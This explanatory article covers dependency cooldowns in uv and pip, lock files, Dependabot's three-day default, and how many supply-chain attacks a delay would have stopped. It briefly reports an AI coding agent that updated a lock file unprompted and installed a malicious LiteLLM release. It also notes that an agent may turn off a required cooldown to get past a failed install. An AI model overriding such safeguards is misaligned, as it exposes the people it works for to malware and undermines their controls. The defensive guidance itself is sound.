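### How cooldowns work in uv and pip

The installer uv has long had an `--exclude-newer` option that ignores files uploaded after a fixed date. Since version 0.9.17, released in December 2025, the option has also accepted relative ages such as "7 days" (Nesbitt, 2026, *package managers need to cool down*). According to pip's *Changelog*, pip 26.0 introduced `--uploaded-prior-to` on 30 January 2026 but accepted only dates. Since version 26.1, released on 26 April, it has also accepted a number of days, written `P7D` for seven. A relative age suits a waiting period because the cutoff moves forward every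 day, while a fixed date is useful for recreating an old environment.

PyPI recommends setting the cooldown once for the whole machine, so that nobody has to remember it. For seven days, the line in uv's configuration file, `uv.toml`, is:

```
exclude-newer = "7 days"
```

The equivalent in pip's configuration file, `pip.conf`, is:

```
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P7D
```

Both tools use the time each file was uploaded to the registry. PyPI records this time itself and includes it in its index, so an attacker cannot backdate an upload. Astral's *Resolution*, part of uv's documentation, states that uv checks the upload time of each file rather than the date of the release. This helps because PyPI's 14-day rule still allows an attacker to add a malicious wheel to a ten-day-old release. A seven-day cooldown would accept the original files and ignore the new wheel.

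Some other registries don't publish upload times. uv treats files from these registries as unavailable, and its error message doesn't mention the cooldown, so a user may conclude that the version doesn't exist. pip instead stops with an error about the missing times, according to its *User Guide*. Neither tool applies the cooldown to code installed directly from a Git repository.

### Dependabot's three-day default

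Many projects use a bot that proposes a code change whenever a dependency has a new version. These bots can spread malware quickly. *Supply chain attacks every other morning*, by the security company GitGuardian, describes how Dependabot upgraded a public repository to the malicious axios release five minutes after its upload in March 2026. GitGuardian found at least 895 public repositories that upgraded to a malicious version. Bots had opened 154 of the proposed changes it could still examine. Projects merged 95 of these, including 50 that another bot merged with no human involved.

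Dependabot has offered an optional cooldown since July 2025. On 14 July 2026, GitHub made three days the default for ordinary version updates (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Dependabot still proposes security updates immediately, and projects can choose another delay or none. The default delays only Dependabot's proposals, so a developer who runs `pip install` on the same project can still get a release that is one minute old.

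Before GitHub changed the default, few projects had chosen a cooldown. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and found that 135 of them (9%) had adopted one by the end of April 2026. Among the configurations with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. The choice of seven days may not reflect how the projects judged the risk. Warnings from security checkers prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, and Nesbitt notes that one such checker, zizmor, by default flags any Dependabot cooldown shorter than seven days.

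### What pins and lock files protect against

A lock file with hashes keeps every dependency unchanged until someone updates it, while a cooldown limits which releases that update can choose.

| Event | Pin on `chatdesk==2.0` | Lock file with hashes | Seven-day cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers publish a malicious chatdesk 2.1 | Protected | Protected | Protected for seven days |
| They publish a malicious version of a dependency | Exposed | Protected | Protected for seven days |
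| A mirror serves an altered copy of an old file | Exposed | Protected | Exposed |
| The team upgrades everything an hour after an attack begins | Exposed | Exposed | Protected |

The last row describes a real infection. During one of the LiteLLM attacks, an AI coding agent decided to update the lock file of an experimental machine-learning project, according to GitGuardian. The update installed and ran the malicious release. The company wasn't monitoring the project and discovered the infection only because of an unusual load on the machine.

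A team should therefore use both a lock file and a cooldown. PyPI warns that the output of `pip freeze` is not a lock file, because it records versions without hashes. Since version 26.2, pip has also applied the cooldown when it installs from `pylock.toml`, the standard lock file format, according to PyPA's *Announcement* (2026). If a teammate's lock file names an hour-old release, installing from it should fail on a machine with a cooldown.

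Lock files are better than cooldowns against a patient attacker. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by SafeDep in which a harmless script, packaged for AI agents, requested a dependency without pinning it. An attacker could publish a malicious version of that dependency long after reviewers had approved the script. If the dependency is obscure, the malware may go unnoticed during a week-long cooldown, and the script will then install it. A lock file would keep the script on the version the reviewers saw.

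### How many attacks a delay would have stopped

William Woodruff popularised the idea of a waiting period in November 2025 with *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*. Nesbitt reports that eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined had exposure windows of less than a week.

A larger review, *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, covers 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to March 2026. It concludes that a seven-day delay would have blocked 11, shortened the exposure in two and made no difference in eight. Five of those eight did not involve a malicious package on a registry. One was an ordinary bug, and another was the SolarWinds breach, in which attackers tampered with a company's own product. Without these five, the delay would have blocked 11 of 16.

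*Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (Dreizler, 2026), a talk about introducing cooldowns at the security company Semgrep, lists ten more recent incidents, some of which are also in the larger review. In an older analysis, the software company JFrog studied six hijacked packages and recommended a 14-day wait, according to Dark Reading's *A 2-Week Prescription for Eliminating Supply Chain Threats*.

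The last three sources give the duration of each attack, which is enough to count how many attacks each delay would have blocked, although none of these sources compares all four delays. The first row uses the attacks on LiteLLM, telnyx and the other packages for which PyPI, maintainers and security companies have published response times.

| Sample | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
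| Nine attacks on PyPI packages, 2022–2026 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| The review of 21 incidents | 6–8 | 8–10 | 11 | At least 11 |
| Dreizler's ten incidents | 5–7 | 7–8 | 8 | 8 |
| JFrog's six packages | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Some figures are ranges because the durations are approximate, such as "about one day". JFrog measured the time to discovery rather than removal, so its row is slightly too favourable.

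Lengthening the delay brings diminishing returns because most of the attacks last only a few hours, so waiting one day is enough to avoid them. Most of the others last for months, so even a two-week wait would not help. In these samples, only the sabotage of node-ipc by its developer in 2022 clearly went undiscovered for between seven and 14 days. JFrog says it took about eight days to discover.

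GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents, apparently the same one, to support the company's three-day default. That review assessed only a seven-day cooldown, but its figures suggest that three days would have stopped most of the same attacks. The better argument for a longer delay is that responses are occasionally slow. One malware report to PyPI waited about 100 hours over a holiday weekend, so a three-day cooldown would have expired before PyPI responded, even if somebody had reported the release as soon as it appeared.

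The samples include only attacks that were discovered and became well known, so they probably make cooldowns look more effective than they are. They also contain few lookalike packages. The malicious packages in *Backstabber's Knife Collection* were available for a median of 67 days before anyone publicly reported them, so a week's delay would have done little against most of them.

### Choosing between one, three and seven days

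A cooldown delays security fixes as well as malware. pip's guide therefore advises users to also run a vulnerability scanner, so that they learn of flaws whenever they update. Larson (2026), in *pip v26.1 adds support for relative dependency cooldowns*, argues that patching should be "a deliberate task" rather than a side effect of always installing the newest version.

Suppose the chatdesk team expects to install a compromised release once every five years if it takes no precautions, and that each clean-up takes 500 hours of work. It would then lose an average of 100 hours a year. Suppose also that cooldowns of one, three and seven days would avoid 80%, 90% and 95% of these attacks.

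The team needs 20 security fixes a year. Each day without one carries a 0.1% chance of a break-in, which would also cost 500 hours. Every day of cooldown then costs

20 × 0.001 × 500 = 10 hours a year

If exceptions for urgent patches let the team install 16 of the 20 fixes immediately, the time lost falls to 2 hours a year for each day of cooldown.

| Cooldown | Loss from malicious releases | Total with no exceptions | Total with exceptions |
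|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 1 day | 20 hours | 30 hours | 22 hours |
| 3 days | 10 hours | 40 hours | 16 hours |
| 7 days | 5 hours | 75 hours | 19 hours |

Without exceptions, one day is best. With exceptions, three days is slightly better than seven, but if only two fixes a year were delayed instead of four, seven days would be better, at 12 hours compared with 13. These inputs are guesses, so a difference of a few hours means little. Seven days is a reasonable choice for a team that acts on security advisories within a day, and it adds a margin for holidays, but one or three days is better for a team that often overlooks advisories.

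*Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* objects that a cooldown can deadlock with the tools that push vulnerability fixes. For instance, a security check may fail a build until it contains the patched version, while the installer blocks that version because it is too new. Dependabot avoids this for two JavaScript package managers by switching off the project's cooldown when it proposes a security update. Nesbitt mentions no equivalent for uv or pip, so a Python team should test in advance that it can install a day-old fix.

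### How an exception can let malware in

The quickest way to install an urgent patch with pip is to set the delay to zero for one command:

```
pip install --uploaded-prior-to=P0D modelroute==1.9.2
```

This command names an exact version of modelroute, but it also removes the delay for the package's dependencies. If attackers compromised one of them that morning, the command can install the malware along with the patch. Adding `--no-deps` stops pip from installing or upgrading dependencies, which works if the patch doesn't need newer ones.

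In uv, a team can exempt one package by setting its `exclude-newer-package` value to `false`. The danger comes later. Unless somebody remembers to remove the exemption, uv will also accept a malicious modelroute 1.9.7 minutes after its upload six months from now. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) recommends giving a date instead:

```
[tool.uv.exclude-newer-package]
modelroute = "2026-12-01T12:00:00Z"
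```

With this setting, uv accepts modelroute files uploaded before noon on 1 December and ignores later ones. Dreizler advises choosing a time just after the last file of the release appeared, since an earlier time may exclude some of its wheels. The team should delete the line once the patch is older than the cooldown, or it won't receive the next update.

An attacker with a stolen token could describe a malicious release as an urgent security fix. Before waiving the waiting period, someone should confirm that an independent advisory lists that version, and compare the release with the previous one.

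### If everyone waits, who notices?

The most common objection to cooldowns is that they depend on other people being harmed first. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people without a cooldown become unpaid testers, and that a malicious release is taken down only after it has harmed them. By this argument, if everybody waited a week, the attack would begin a week later.

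Some attacks fit this description. A computer crash exposed the March attack on LiteLLM, a blocked Google account was the first public sign of the Ultralytics attack, and a user who examined the code reported the attack on elementary-data.

But scanners examine new releases whether or not anyone installs them. Endor Labs says it flagged lightning within five minutes, and Aisle says it did the same for October's LiteLLM release. Scanners may also have detected the March versions of LiteLLM and the malicious elementary-data release well before users reported them.

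The objection is stronger for reporting. Scanners may already have detected the malicious LiteLLM release in March, but PyPI received no reports of it for 79 minutes, and the 13 it then received came from users. If more people adopt cooldowns, fewer users will install malware early and report it, so PyPI will depend more on security companies to report what they find. If a company warned only its own customers, everyone else would install the malware when their cooldowns ended.

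A cooldown helps least against malware that no scanner recognises. If everyone waited seven days and the first victims then took three hours to notice the attack, it would reach about as many people as it does today, but a week later. In practice, people wait for different lengths of time, because neither pip nor uv applies a cooldown unless the user sets one, and those who do choose different lengths.

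### Attackers who wait longer

Attackers can adapt by publishing malware that stays inactive for two weeks. A sandbox test during the first few days would probably show nothing unusual. GitHub acknowledges that a waiting period does little against dormant backdoors.

An attacker who waits risks being discovered first, though. The dormant code is in the package from the first day, so scanners that read files can find it before it runs. The maintainers also have two weeks to notice a release they didn't make or to revoke the stolen token. An attacker can hide more by downloading the payload later, as one file in October's LiteLLM release was designed to do, but the package still has to contain the instruction to download it. A seven-day cooldown therefore gives defenders more time even against delayed malware, provided somebody examines the code instead of just watching for damage.

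A cooldown can protect against compromised build systems when packages come from public registries, although GitHub also lists these compromises among the attacks that a cooldown does little to stop. The October release came from LiteLLM's own build system, and PyPI quarantined it after about 100 minutes, so even a one-day cooldown would have protected people who installed it from PyPI.

### Notebooks, containers and nightly builds

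Machine-learning teams create many short-lived environments, and a setting on a developer's laptop doesn't apply to most of them. A hosted notebook often begins with a cell that runs `pip install` on a new machine. The person who writes the notebook can add `--uploaded-prior-to=P7D` to that command, after checking that the machine has pip 26.1 or later.

A container build has the same problem, because it doesn't read the developer's personal configuration. A team can set the rule in its base image with two environment variables, `PIP_UPLOADED_PRIOR_TO=P7D` and `UV_EXCLUDE_NEWER="7 days"`. Semgrep notes that uv's variable also covers tools that aren't listed in any project file. These settings apply only to Python packages, so they would not have protected anyone who downloaded LiteLLM's infected container image in October. The team should pin images by digest, a hash of the image's contents,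 instead of by a tag such as `latest`.

PyTorch needs special treatment because many users install it from the project's own index rather than from PyPI. In a proposed fix to a software project, gsprochette reported that a general cooldown in uv had made PyTorch impossible to install from that index because the wheels there had no upload dates. The fix moved the one-week rule from uv's general settings to its entry for PyPI, so that it no longer applied to other indexes.

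Packages from PyTorch's index then have no waiting period, so the team should lock them with hashes. The rule still helps people who test nightly builds. The nightly build itself did not come from PyPI, but the malicious torchtriton did, so a seven-day rule on PyPI would have blocked it.

A cooldown on the nightly build itself would defeat the purpose of installing it, which is to get yesterday's code. It is safer to choose one dated build, record its hashes and test it on a machine without valuable credentials.

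### Coding agents and a rule that covers everything

A coding agent may choose both the packages it installs and the installer it uses. GitGuardian warns that an agent might use pip on a machine where the team has configured only uv, so it recommends setting a cooldown in every package manager, including those nobody currently uses. Semgrep added a rule to `CLAUDE.md`, the instruction file its coding assistant reads, that requires a one-week cooldown in every new project. Such an instruction helps with routine work, but an agent can overlook it or turn the cooldown off to get past a failed install.

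An organisation can enforce the waiting period more reliably in a package proxy, a server that fetches packages from PyPI for its staff. Cloudsmith sells such a service, and its *your upstream is not your friend* describes policies that hold a new package, mark it for review or block it with a message.

| Where the team sets the cooldown | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Project file | uv in that project | pip and other projects |
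| User's configuration files | pip and uv on one person's machine | Hosted notebooks and container builds |
| Environment variables in a base image | pip and uv in containers built from it | Other images and commands that override the rule |
| Company package proxy | Every machine that uses the proxy | Direct downloads from PyPI |

The proxy covers notebooks, containers and agents only if the network also blocks direct access to PyPI. Its administrators must be able to approve an urgent patch quickly, at any hour, or developers will try to bypass the proxy. They should also keep the cooldowns on individual machines, because a laptop on a home network may not use the proxy.
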